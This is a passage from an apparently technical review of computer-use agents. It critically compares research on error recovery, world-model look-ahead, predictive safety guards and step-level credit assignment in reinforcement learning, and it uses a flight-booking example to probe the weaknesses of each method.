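| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 | 70 | 26.98% | 6.37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 120 | 70 | 17.85% | 5.15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 120 | 50 | 12.04% | 5.29% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | – | 7.26% | 7.82% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 120 | 50 | 0.86% | 1.44% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover by themselves, but the fall from 27% to 6% for Claude may have another explanation. ReTrace checks the state in which the agent stops, and an agent in the implicit condition has no reason to stop at the target. If it closes a window opened by mistake in one step and then spends nine steps continuing the task, its final screen no longer matches the target, and ReTrace records a failure. The low rates therefore show that agents don't stay in the earlier state,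 not that they can't correct a mistake. A better measure for this condition would be how often the agent goes on to finish the task.

The explicit condition avoids this problem because the agent's only task is to return to a given state. Success rates across the two benchmarks averaged 17.86 percentage points higher than in the implicit condition, and the general models gained most. Part of the difference is presumably because the agent knows where to stop. Still, no agent recovered reliably, even though the researchers had told it that something was wrong and which state to restore, both of which it would have to work out itself on a real task.

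EvoCUA did worst, restoring at most 4.4% of the one-step errors on OSWorld across various settings when told to recover, while UI-TARS restored 27% to 32%. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken the ability to go back. But EvoCUA restored 14% to 20% on WindowsAgentArena, and the agents faced different tasks because each was tested on its own successful runs. Slide editing made up 38% of EvoCUA's OSWorld cases, and none involved Chrome, which made up 25% of UI-TARS's cases. A proper test of the suggestion would compare the same model before and after such training.

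*Recovery-Bench* tests agents on naturally occurring errors by starting them in the environments left by failed runs and giving them the action histories of those runs. GPT-5 did comparatively badly on fresh terminal tasks but considerably better in the recovery version, so scores on fresh tasks may be a poor predictor of how well an agent recovers from errors.

### Whether going back helps to finish the task

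Going back is useful only if the agent then does better. To estimate the possible gain, Bang and colleagues took 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA and had another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, mark the error in each. Using reset and replay, they restored an earlier point exactly and let EvoCUA continue from there up to five times. They compared continuing from the start of the task, the step just before the error, a random earlier step and a step chosen by Qwen3.6-Plus.

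Resuming from any of the later points led to more successes than restarting from the beginning, given the same number of attempts. The advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts and shrank as it got more. Even resuming from a random step was better than restarting, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on finding the best place to resume. Presumably the agent benefits from keeping work it had already done correctly.

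However, this estimate depends on how soon the detector flags an error. If it flags a wrong flight date only on the payment page, going back one step restores a checkout page with the same wrong date. The experiment also measures the benefit of perfect restoration, which the agents in the recovery tests were far from achieving.

In the end-to-end test, the agents had to restore the state themselves. Qwen3.6-Plus monitored each run, and when it flagged an error, the agent switched to recovery for up to ten steps. Qwen3.5-9B solved 39.4% of the tasks without recovery and 44.3% with the most successful version, which gave the agent its history up to the target but not the steps that led to the error. The other three versions raised the success rate by 0.8 to 1.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

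Bang and colleagues also compared four agents using a version in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a description of the target. The score rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS and from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA. They take the declines as a sign that poor recovery can make a run worse. That is plausible, but each condition had only two runs, and each change was no larger than roughly the variation between runs.

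The gains may also have other causes. The agent received a warning from Qwen3.6-Plus when it had gone wrong, and recovery steps didn't count towards the 50-step limit. Isolating the benefit of going back would require a comparison with an agent that gets the same warnings and extra steps but continues from where it is.

A failed recovery can mislead the agent, because after each attempt the program cut the agent's history back to the target and told it that the environment had been restored, even if it hadn't been. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen after the recovery, but the agent went on scrolling through a font menu that was no longer open. In a flight booking, cutting the history could remove the agent's only record of a payment, and it might pay again.

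### Training agents to undo

In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the before-and-after comparison that the ReTrace results lack. In one of their tests, Action Reversal, a model sees a phone action and the screens before and after it, then chooses which of several actions would undo it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct answers, another Gemini model wrote the wrong ones, and people filtered the 420 test questions.

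The base model, InternVL2.5-8B, answered 48.3% of the questions correctly. After ordinary training on screens, mostly on locating and describing elements, it answered 40.7% correctly, or 32 fewer questions. In a related test, the model had to judge whether an action had achieved a stated purpose. After the training, its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 21.6% on actions that had failed and rose from 74.5% to 94.4% on actions that had succeeded. The training seems to have made the model much more likely to judge that an action had worked. This supports the suspicion that ordinary interface training can weaken skills needed for recovery, at least in a small model.

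When Wu and colleagues added examples of these tests to the training, the score on Action Reversal rose to 93.8%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.7%. Some of this gain may come from the model learning to pick the phone's Back button without understanding the screens. The button's effect varies between apps, so they never used it as a wrong answer, and it was correct whenever it appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had an advantage because it had written the answers. Models only choose an answer, so the test doesn't measure whether the action would restore anything beyond the screen.

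Wu and colleagues ran more informative tests in a simulated phone environment, training agents on easier tasks and testing them on harder ones. Without examples of correcting errors, the agent solved 14.6% of the harder tasks. Adding such examples before the practice phase raised this to 23.6%, and correcting the agent's own mistakes during practice as well raised it to 34.7%. But the corrections during practice included the action the agent should have taken in the first place, so the last gain may come partly from making fewer mistakes.

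When the correction was to press Back, Wu and colleagues also assumed that the next screen would be identical to the one before the mistake, and built the following training example on that screen. This assumption is risky. It often holds for a wrongly opened menu, but pressing Back does not undo a payment, even if it returns the agent to the checkout page.

### Going back, starting again and undoing effects

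In *PrecogUI*, Kang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) separate three operations that they had earlier grouped as rollback. Navigation recovery uses buttons such as Back, Close or Home and then checks the screen. An episode restart returns to the start of the benchmark task. Checkpoint restoration loads a snapshot, which works only in emulators that support it. They don't claim that any of these can undo an effect outside the device.

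PrecogUI is a phone agent that predicts the next screen layout and keeps a memory of earlier problems. Kang and colleagues tested it partly on InterfereBench, their own set of long tasks with added pop-ups, blank screens and layout changes. It started a recovery in 18.6% of the episodes and resumed successfully in 71.2% of those, and it needed a restart in 2.7% of all episodes. On two other sets of phone tasks, it started a recovery in 12% to 16% of episodes, with success rates of about 70% and 73%.

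These rates are much higher than those in ReTrace, but the criterion for recovery is easier to meet. Closing a pop-up can count as a recovery, the agent judges success from the screen, and nobody replays the remaining actions to look for hidden changes. The rates also combine navigation recovery with checkpoint restoration, so they don't show how often the agent got back by its own actions. In a separate comparison on disturbed tasks, adding the controller that handles retries and recovery raised the success rate from 61.8% to 68.4%. The controller also handles problems before the agent acts, so recovery may account for only part of that gain.

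If an agent has paid for the wrong flight, restarting on the live site begins a second booking without cancelling the first, and restoring the phone could erase the local record of the purchase. Kang and colleagues excluded purchases and messages from their autonomous tests and recommend that a deployed system ask the user to confirm such actions.

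## Experiments on predicting results before acting

An agent that can't undo an action, such as a payment, can try to predict its result before taking it. A world model predicts the next state or screen from the current screen and a proposed action. In a typical design, the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and another model, the judge, picks the action with the best predicted result. The agent carries out only that action on the site, which avoids the damage that search agents can do on branches they later abandon.

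### Predictions in words

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives irreversible actions, such as submitting an order, as a main reason for building WebDreamer. In WebDreamer, GPT-4o proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it briefly describes what would change on the page. To look further ahead, it imagines a next action and predicts again. GPT-4o then scores each imagined sequence 1, 0.5 or 0, as in Koh and colleagues' tree search, and the program averages several scores for each sequence. The agent executes the action with the best score, reads the real page and starts again.

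WebDreamer solved 23.6% of 233 VisualWebArena tasks by looking one step ahead. The same agent without look-ahead solved 17.6%, and tree search solved 26.2%. WebDreamer took three to four minutes per task, compared with 12 to 16 for tree search. It also works on live sites, which tree search cannot reset. There it raised the number of solved tasks from 26 to 37 out of 100 on part of Online-Mind2Web, and from 21 to 26 out of 104 on Mind2Web-Live.

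Looking two or three steps ahead reduced the gain. GPT-4o tended to generate next actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so every candidate action seemed to lead towards success. Gu and colleagues also removed the predictions and had the scorer rate the actions directly. This helped only a little on the shopping tasks, which suggested that the predictions themselves were useful.

The scoring rule is a poor fit for irreversible actions. At the airline's checkout, the predicted result of paying is a confirmation page, which makes the task look complete and scores 1. Opening the itinerary panel is at best on track and scores 0.5. So the agent would pay without checking the travel dates, unless the judge noticed they were still unconfirmed.

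There is also a limit on what any prediction of this kind can reveal. The world model sees only what the agent has seen, so its predicted screen $\hat{o}$ carries no further information about the hidden state:

$$P(s \mid h, a, \hat{o}) = P(s \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the history before the action $a$, and $s$ is the state at that moment. A world model may have learned in training how airline sites usually behave, which can help the judge, but it can't determine which month the server has stored for this booking.

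Shen and colleagues addressed a different weakness of WebDreamer, which has to execute one of its candidate actions even if all of them look bad. Like WebDreamer, their agent, WAC, predicts one step ahead in words and has a judge score each action 0, 0.5 or 1. If no action reaches a set threshold, WAC sends the judge's reasons back to the model that proposes actions, which then tries again. The world model can also suggest what to do before the agent proposes anything.

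WAC solved 24.5% of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 22.7% for both WebDreamer and an agent without look-ahead. On Online-Mind2Web, WAC solved 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7% and the agent without look-ahead 12.7%. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is about four tasks on each benchmark. In the ablation on 56 tasks, each of WAC's two additions led to one more solved task. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

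Shen and colleagues cite the risk of irreversible mistakes as a reason for WAC, but they measured only task success, so the results don't show whether WAC avoided any such mistakes. Once WAC has used up its attempts, it also executes the highest-scoring action even if that action is below the threshold.

### Replacing predictions with real screens

Poor results from look-ahead could mean that the predictions are wrong or that the judge can't use them. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, researchers at Oregon State University gave the judge real future screenshots instead of predicted ones to find out which. If look-ahead still didn't help, better predictions of the same screens probably wouldn't either.

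The experiment used 360 desktop tasks from OSWorld. At each step, a model proposed three actions. The program then took a snapshot of the machine and loaded it into three other virtual machines, each of which carried out one of the actions. In tests that looked two or three steps ahead, the model continued from there in each copy. The same model, acting as judge, compared the resulting screenshots and chose a sequence, and the program executed only the first action of that sequence on the main machine.

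Judging by screenshots, the copies were accurate. Their screens differed from the main machine's in 0.97% of about 238,000 states. In a sample of about 40 mismatches, about 70% were changes on web pages, such as different advertisements. Most of the rest were differences in how programs ran, such as an installation taking slightly longer in the copy.

However, the copies still connect to the same outside servers. If all three candidates for the flight booking involved pressing "pay", each copy could buy a ticket, so the method is suitable only for work inside the virtual machine.

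Each task also came with a tutorial. People had found 110 of the tutorials online and tested them. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 after searching the web and seeing the task and its first screenshot. In the main comparison, both the model that proposed actions and the judge received the tutorial. The table shows success rates with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Help given to the agent | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
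|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% |
| Judge and tutorial | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| The same, with one step predicted in words | 40.2% | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| The same, with one real future step | 43.1% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| The same, with two real future steps | 45.6% | 57.7% | 70.1% |
| The same, with three real future steps | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

With tutorials, adding three real future steps raised the success rate by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-32B (about two tasks) and 1.3 points for Qwen3.8-27B (about five tasks). Neither gain was statistically significant. Predictions in words did no better than the tutorial and judge alone, and did clearly worse with the smallest model.

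The three runs of Qwen3-VL-32B without look-ahead had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a true gain of three or four points from look-ahead. But the tutorial raised the same model's score by ten points, so look-ahead was still much less useful than the tutorial.

### When look-ahead did help

Without tutorials, real screenshots did help Qwen3-VL-32B, the only model tested this way, but only when they went two steps ahead.

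| Look-ahead, no tutorial | 15-step limit | 50-step limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| One real step | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| Two real steps | 48.0% | 50.6% |

Knowing the next screen exactly made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the agent sees that screen anyway after it acts, and on most desktop tasks it can then correct a mistake. If it clicks the wrong month in a calendar, the results page shows the error one step later. Look-ahead therefore saves the agent only a step or two on these tasks.

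The claim that tutorials make look-ahead unnecessary is better supported at the 15-step limit than at the 50-step limit. At 15 steps, two real future steps added 4.2 points without tutorials and made almost no difference with them (51.6% compared with 51.7%). At 50 steps, the gains were 3.2 points without tutorials and 0.3 points with them, a difference not much larger than run-to-run variation could produce.

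The experiments also included 169 tasks in scientific software, many with low step limits. In one, the agent had five steps to travel to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program. Its tutorial listed three ways to do this after selecting the planet, but only right-clicking worked because the tutorial left out a step needed for the other two. Without look-ahead, the agent tried one that failed and ran out of steps. With look-ahead, it tried all three on copies and chose the one that worked.

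Celestia was one of the programs where real screenshots seemed to help most. With Qwen3-VL-32B, two steps of look-ahead raised the success rate on its 33 tasks from 28.3% to 41.4%. On the 26 tasks in Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, the rate fell from 15.4% to zero. Over all 169 tasks, the rate rose only from 40.2% to 40.4%, so the result for any one program may not mean much.

The Neptune example suggests that these benchmarks may understate how much look-ahead could help with irreversible actions. An agent with 50 steps can often use trial and error instead of look-ahead, because a failed attempt in Celestia only uses up a step. A failed attempt at a non-refundable booking can cost the fare, which extra steps don't recover. The success rate also counts harmless and harmful failures alike, so it may not change even if look-ahead prevents serious damage.

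### Why the real future was not enough

The value of an action can be written in terms of where it leads. If the only reward comes at the end and the run hasn't ended within $H$ steps, then

$$Q^{\pi}(h_t,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,V^{\pi}(h_{t+H}) \mid h_t,\ a,\ \pi \text{ afterwards}\,\right]$$

Real screenshots give the judge one sample of the later history $h_{t+H}$, but it still has to estimate $V$, the chance of success from there. When an action finishes the task, even a perfect view of the next few screens helps little if the judge can't recognise that the task is finished.

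An analysis of 2,116 failed runs with real screenshots supports this explanation. The researchers sorted the failures in 30 tasks by hand, defined nine causes, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the rest. The most common cause was failing to understand whether a screen satisfied the instruction. Another common cause was the judge misreading the progress shown in the future screenshots.

In one run, the task was to bring back the last closed browser tab. The agent pressed the right keys and the tab returned, but the judge chose to press the same keys again instead of stopping. In another run, where the agent was looking for a setting, the judge wrote that the agent's last action had made no visible progress and that earlier scrolling hadn't found the setting, but then chose to keep scrolling.

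Gemini agreed with the researchers on the main cause in 90% of the examples they had labelled by hand, so the categories are probably reasonable. But a list of causes in failed runs doesn't show how much a better judge would improve the agent. A direct test would keep the same screenshots and replace the judge with the benchmark's grader, at least for actions that might finish the task. A similar replacement improved Koh and colleagues' search agent.

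Better judgement would not solve the problem of delay. Errors in Hu and colleagues' tasks took a median of 17 steps to surface, so the next three screens may look normal even to a careful judge. Looking 17 steps ahead would take far more computation, and the later screens would depend heavily on what the agent did in between.

The judge can also miss hidden state, because it is given only screenshots of the copied machines. It would miss a changed configuration file, for example, even though the file is on the copy's disk. For work inside a virtual machine, the program could also compare the files. For the flight booking, pressing "pay" might produce a receipt with the date, but the agent can get that receipt only by paying.

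### Whether a trained judge needs the prediction

The Oregon State judges had no special training. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, asked whether predicted screens help a judge that has learned to rank actions. They call the improvement the decision value of the predictions:

$$DV = M(\text{judge with predictions}) - M(\text{judge without them})$$

$M$ is any measure of how well the judge chooses, and both judges have the same training data and candidates. The researchers used recorded phone tasks and counted an action as correct if it matched the one in the recording. For $M$ they used AUROC, which is roughly the probability that a correct action scores higher than an incorrect one. Predicted screens changed AUROC by −0.0003 with one set of candidates and +0.0005 with another, which is effectively zero. Training the judge had raised AUROC by 0.17 to 0.18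 over the agent's own confidence.

This is what one would expect if a trained judge can already infer everything in the predictions from the current screen. It doesn't contradict WebDreamer's ablation, because how much predictions improve decisions depends on how good the judge is without them. In another test, Tang and colleagues gave identical predictions to three untrained judges. Compared with taking the agent's first choice, accuracy rose by 2.5 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and fell by 1.4 points with the small model that had proposed the actions.

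Predicting results can also make agents worse at some tasks. On MiniWob, a set of short artificial web tasks, look-ahead raised one agent's overall success rate from 28.5% to 38.9%. But on tasks involving dates, it lowered that agent's rate from 85% to zero and a larger agent's from 90% to zero. An agent can therefore improve on average and still fail completely at a step like choosing a flight date.

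The agent also couldn't easily tell when to trust a prediction. Comparing the predicted screen with the real next screen distinguished useful changes to the agent's decision from harmful ones fairly well, but the real screen isn't available until after the action. With the two Claude judges, signals available before the action, such as the world model's confidence, distinguished them at close to chance level.

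### Whether prediction prevents harmful actions

The experiments above all measured task success or agreement with recorded actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured safety directly. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could consult predictions as advice, and agents with a gate that blocked any action whose predicted result looked unsafe and required the agent to propose another. The table gives scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with written policies.

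| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no prediction | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four models, while advice had mixed effects. On a second benchmark, which simulates household tasks, the gate raised the rate of confirmed safe success from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three models.

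It is less clear that the predictions caused the improvements. Some of the safety gains remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions in several ways, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider. Even when the researchers had verified a prediction in a sandbox, agents still violated policies later in the run.

The predictions were also least reliable for risky steps, where they mattered most. The models often missed many of these steps but still had high overall accuracy, because most steps are safe. If one step in 20 is risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Risk predictions became markedly worse the further ahead the models predicted.

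Predictive guards can also raise false alarms. *SafePred* (2026) describes a predictive guard for computer-use agents and reports better safety and task success with closed models as the predictor. Open-weight models without extra training often classified reasonable exploration as high risk. In the flight booking example, a guard using one of these models might block the click that opens the itinerary panel.

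None of these scores counts irreversible harm separately. HarnessAudit's safety score measures whether the agent followed its policies, and a policy breach may be easy to reverse. To measure prevented harm, researchers could run the same gate on copies of a site with real predictions, corrupted predictions and no predictions, then count the lasting database changes that the user didn't want.

The gate also used about 850,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per task on HarnessAudit, 6.3 times as many as the agent without predictions. *DreamGuard* (2026) tries to reduce this kind of computation by replacing the language model's look-ahead with a small recurrent network that keeps a running estimate of risk. An agent could also predict only before actions that might be irreversible, such as the payment in a 30-step booking, but it would first have to recognise them.

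## Training comparisons of step-level credit methods

Unlike look-ahead, which is used while the agent works, training is meant to improve the agent's choices in advance. But GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit, so it can't separate a misclick from the correct steps around it. Several recent methods keep GRPO's groups of runs and change how credit is divided among the steps. They reuse runs that GRPO needs anyway, so they take far less compute than rerunning a task hundreds of times from each step.

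Most tests of these methods use ALFWorld and WebShop, two simulations that researchers can restart at will. ALFWorld is a text environment with household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and has a limit of 50 steps. WebShop is an online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request, usually within 15 steps.

### Comparing actions taken from the same page

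Lang Feng and co-authors introduced Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, or GiGPO, in 2025. When several runs of a task reach the same observation, GiGPO groups the steps that the agent took from there and compares what followed. In the notation of *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a step gets the advantage

$$A^{S}_t = \frac{\hat g_t - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

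Here $\hat g_t$ is the discounted reward from that step onwards, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\hat g_t$ in the group, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. GiGPO adds $A^S$, multiplied by a fixed weight $\omega$, to GRPO's run-level advantage $A^E$, so the total is $A^E + \omega A^S$.

Suppose an agent makes eight runs at booking a flight and two succeed. Four of the runs, including both successes, reach the same calendar page. The agent clicks the right month in both successful runs and in a third, which fails because it later misspells the passenger's name. In the fourth run, it clicks the wrong month and fails. Ignoring discounting, the clicks in the two successful runs get a step-level advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. This comparison is fairer than GRPO's because it covers only runs in which the agent faced the same choice. But the right click in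 the third run gets the same penalty as the wrong click in the fourth, because of the later misspelling.

Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, address this problem by joining the runs into a graph. Each node is a state that one or more runs visited, and each edge is an action that led from one state to another. If $d(s)$ is the smallest number of steps in the graph from state $s$ to a success, the state's potential and the reward for an action are

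$$\Phi(s) = \gamma^{d(s)}, \qquad \tilde r_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

RewardFlow gives a state with no recorded route to success a potential of zero. It compares the rewards of actions taken from the same node and adds the result to the run-level advantage.

In the example, suppose the shortest successful route from the calendar takes ten steps and $\gamma = 0.9$. The calendar page has a potential of 0.349 and the results page for the right month has 0.387, so clicking the right month gets about +0.039 in all three runs. If no run recovered from the wrong month, the wrong click gets −0.349. After normalisation, the three right clicks get +0.58 each and the wrong click gets −1.73. The misspelling no longer affects the credit for the calendar step.

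But the shortest route is an optimistic measure because it ignores how often the route works. Feng and colleagues show that even in a complete graph, the potential can exceed the best achievable discounted value. Suppose in one run the agent pays without opening the itinerary panel, and the date happens to be right. The checkout page is then one step from success, and paying earns +0.1. If the agent opens the panel instead and can pay from there, it is still one step from success, so opening the panel earns nothing and the step-level signal favours skipping the check.

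Averaging over routes would account for failures. Feng and colleagues tried a form of averaging, and it worked about as well as the shortest route on ALFWorld (62.5% compared with 62.8%). It did much worse on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (33.6% compared with 49.5%), where a move always has the same effect and one success proves that a route works. A live website is less predictable, so the shortest route may be a poorer guide there.

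### Re-weighting steps in hindsight

HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, asks the model how likely each of its actions looks once it has been shown the successful outcome. Let $h_t$ be this hindsight score, averaged over the action's tokens so that long actions aren't penalised, and let $\bar h$ be its mean over the run. HCAPO calculates

$$\rho_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{h_t}{\bar h}\right), \qquad Q^{H}_t = \rho_t\, \gamma^{T-t} R$$

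where "clip" keeps the ratio within set limits. It then normalises $Q^H$ across the group and adds a multiple of it to GRPO's advantage.

In the underlying theory, the ratio is the action's hindsight probability divided by its original probability. HCAPO divides by the run's average instead. Chakrabarti and Indurthi point out that an action may score highly in hindsight only because it was likely all along. Their method, RELACE, scores each action with and without the outcome, takes the ratio of the two scores, and divides it by the run's mean ratio.

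Suppose a successful run has two steps. The agent clicks the right month, which scores 0.5 beforehand and 0.8 in hindsight, and types the passenger's name, which scores 0.95 both times. HCAPO gives the month a weight of 0.91 and the name 1.09. RELACE gives them 1.23 and 0.77, which is more sensible because the outcome is informative only about the month. RELACE also compares the weighted rewards only among steps taken from matching observations.

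Neither method's weights help locate a mistake in a failed run. The weights multiply the final reward, so if $R = 0$, every weighted value is zero whatever the hindsight scores are. RELACE can still give a failed step a negative advantage if other runs succeeded from the same page, but that advantage comes from comparing runs, not from hindsight.

Hindsight may also undervalue checks. Once the model has been told that the booking was correct, opening the itinerary panel can seem unnecessary to it. Both methods remove negative step-level corrections from successful runs, which reduces this problem, but a check could still get less credit than other steps. Tan and colleagues found that HCAPO's agents finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO's. They attribute this to fewer redundant actions, but they classify actions as redundant using the same hindsight scores.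 A better test would be to count how often each agent verified the product before buying it.

### Mixing the two kinds of credit

GACA, or Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment, keeps GiGPO's two advantages but changes their proportions from step to step. It measures how surprising each response was to the model, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and divides this by the run's average to get a score $c_t$. With the default settings, the credit is

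$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1), \qquad A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E + \lambda_t A^S$$

Suppose half the runs succeed, so a successful run has $A^E = 1$. One of its steps starts from a page where every visiting run went on to succeed equally quickly, so $A^S = 0$. The step gets a credit of 0.45 if the response was routine, with $c_t = 0.2$, and zero if it was twice as surprising as average.

The idea is that an unsure model is probably choosing between actions with different consequences, which makes the local comparison more informative. But surprise measures the model's uncertainty, not how much the action matters. An agent that confidently clicks the wrong month or pays for the wrong flight gets a low $c_t$, so GACA gives the local comparison less weight at those steps.

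### What the scores show

The table gives success rates in per cent from each paper's own training runs. All models are from the Qwen2.5 family, and sizes are in billions of parameters. For RewardFlow and the two methods trained alongside it, the spread is the standard deviation over three seeds. HCAPO's results are also averages over three seeds. For GACA on ALFWorld, the spread covers three evaluations of a single trained model, so it excludes variation between training runs.

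| Runs by | Method | Size | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GRPO | 1.5B | 49.5 ± 3.0 | 45.1 ± 0.5 |
| | GiGPO | 1.5B | 50.8 ± 2.8 | 60.7 ± 4.8 |
| | RewardFlow | 1.5B | 62.8 ± 1.8 | 66.4 ± 5.9 |
| | GRPO | 3B | 49.2 ± 3.6 | 49.0 ± 4.0 |
| | GiGPO | 3B | 64.6 ± 0.4 | 62.0 ± 5.9 |
| | RewardFlow | 3B | 75.5 ± 3.2 | 62.7 ± 3.2 |
| | GRPO | 7B | 70.6 ± 2.0 | 65.1 ± 3.5 |
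| | GiGPO | 7B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 70.6 ± 0.9 |
| | RewardFlow | 7B | 84.6 ± 4.5 | 74.7 ± 3.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | HCAPO | 1.5B | 87.0 ± 4.1 | 68.5 ± 1.0 |
| | HCAPO | 7B | 91.4 ± 2.3 | 73.8 ± 2.8 |
| Chakrabarti and Indurthi | RELACE | 1.5B | 96.35 | 79.43 |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* | GACA | 1.5B | 96.88 ± 0.64 | 80.99 ± 2.24 |
| | GACA | 7B | 98.18 ± 0.37 | 83.59 ± 3.38 |

The methods should not be ranked on their published scores, because results for the same method vary between papers. GiGPO with the 1.5B model scores 50.8% on ALFWorld in Feng and colleagues' runs, but other papers quote 86.7% and 93.3% from other training set-ups. The HCAPO, RELACE and GACA papers all take the baselines in their main comparisons from earlier publications, and even these copied figures differ. Tan and colleagues give GiGPO 72.8% on WebShop with the 7B model, slightly below HCAPO's 73.8%.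 The GACA paper gives GiGPO 75.2% for the same benchmark and model size, which would put it ahead of HCAPO.

Feng and colleagues' rows allow a fairer comparison. RewardFlow beat GiGPO at every model size on both benchmarks, but its lead was large relative to the spread only for the two smaller models on ALFWorld. In a separate ALFWorld test with the 3B model, giving GiGPO RewardFlow's rules for matching states and removing invalid actions raised its score from 75.2% to 78.6%. RewardFlow reached 82.8%, so nearly half of its lead in that test came from better data preparation rather than the graph rewards.

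Step-level credit was also a poor substitute for the final grade. On ALFWorld, the 3B model scored 13.5% untrained, 7.0% when trained with only RewardFlow's step-level credit, 59.4% with only run-level credit, and 75.5% with both.

GACA's most useful evidence is its ablation with the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, where all versions used the same training protocol. Uniform run-level credit alone reached 85.94%, step-level credit alone 84.60%, the best fixed mixture 93.05%, and GACA 96.88%. The run-level result is close to the 86.7% that the paper quotes for GiGPO, which suggests that much of GACA's lead over published baselines comes from other parts of the training.

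When the researchers shuffled GACA's scores among the steps of each run, success fell to 88.54%. They take this as evidence that the weights have to go to the right steps. That is plausible, but the shuffled version also did four points worse than a version with a fixed weight close to the same average, so either random weights are harmful or results vary by several points between training runs. The researchers also chose the checkpoint with the best validation score out of 60, which tends to inflate the result. Repeating each version with several training seeds would show how much of the gain is real.

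### Identical pages, different carts

All the methods that compare steps need a rule for deciding when two runs were in the same situation, and hidden state causes errors in applying it. Suppose four runs reach checkout pages that look identical. In two of them the cart holds the right date, and the agent pays and succeeds. In the other two the date is wrong. The agent remembers seeing the wrong month earlier, so it opens the itinerary panel in both runs and repairs one booking. The table shows the step-level advantages without discounting or division by the standard deviation.

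| Cart | Action | Final reward | Grouped by page | Grouped by page and cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | Pay | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Right date | Pay | 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong date | Open panel | 1 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Wrong date | Open panel | 0 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

When steps are grouped by page, opening the panel averages −0.25 and paying averages +0.25. Training would therefore discourage the agent from opening the panel, even though that is the only way to fix a wrong cart. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because the agent opens the panel mainly when the cart is already wrong.

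RewardFlow has another problem if it treats the two checkout pages as one node. The graph then contains a route from the wrong month through the shared checkout page to a correct booking, although no agent could follow it. Clicking the wrong month would earn the same +0.039 as clicking the right one. GiGPO avoids this error at the calendar page because it uses the reward each run actually received, much as Monte Carlo estimates cope better with hidden state than TD.

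Feng and colleagues' theory assumes that merged states allow the same actions and can lead to the same next states. To come closer to meeting this assumption, their method matches states on relevant parts of the history as well as the observation, using rules written for each environment. On an airline site, those rules would have to include the selected month.

Matching the full history would avoid false matches but leave almost no steps to compare, because eight runs rarely share the same history for long. In RewardFlow and RELACE, a step without a match gets a step-level advantage of zero, so it receives only the uniform credit that these methods were meant to improve on.

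HGPO (He et al., 2026) compromises by combining groups that match on different amounts of history. In He and colleagues' own runs with the 1.5B model, as quoted in the GACA paper, success rose from GiGPO's 93.29% to 94.85% on ALFWorld and from 73.24% to 78.12% on WebShop. With the 7B model, the gains were 0.3 and 1.5 points. Such small gains may mean that false matches are rare or harmless on these benchmarks, but that may not hold for a site that keeps a cart on its server.

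### Training an agent to remember

Better credit assignment doesn't help an agent that has forgotten what it saw. AMBER (Savadikar et al.) addresses this by making the agent's step-by-step notes append-only, so the agent can add to them but can't change or delete them. The alternative is overwrite memory, in which the agent rewrites a single summary at each step and has to copy every important fact into the new version.

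They trained both kinds on WebArena's sites, first on example runs and then with GRPO. Every note in a run received the same credit as the actions, with no reward of its own, so the agent had to learn from the final grade alone that recording a fact at step 3 would help at step 15.

The table shows average success rates over five evaluation runs on WebArena Lite. The agent with reasoning history kept its earlier reasoning and actions but no separate notes. The agent with full context kept every earlier page but was not trained on these tasks.

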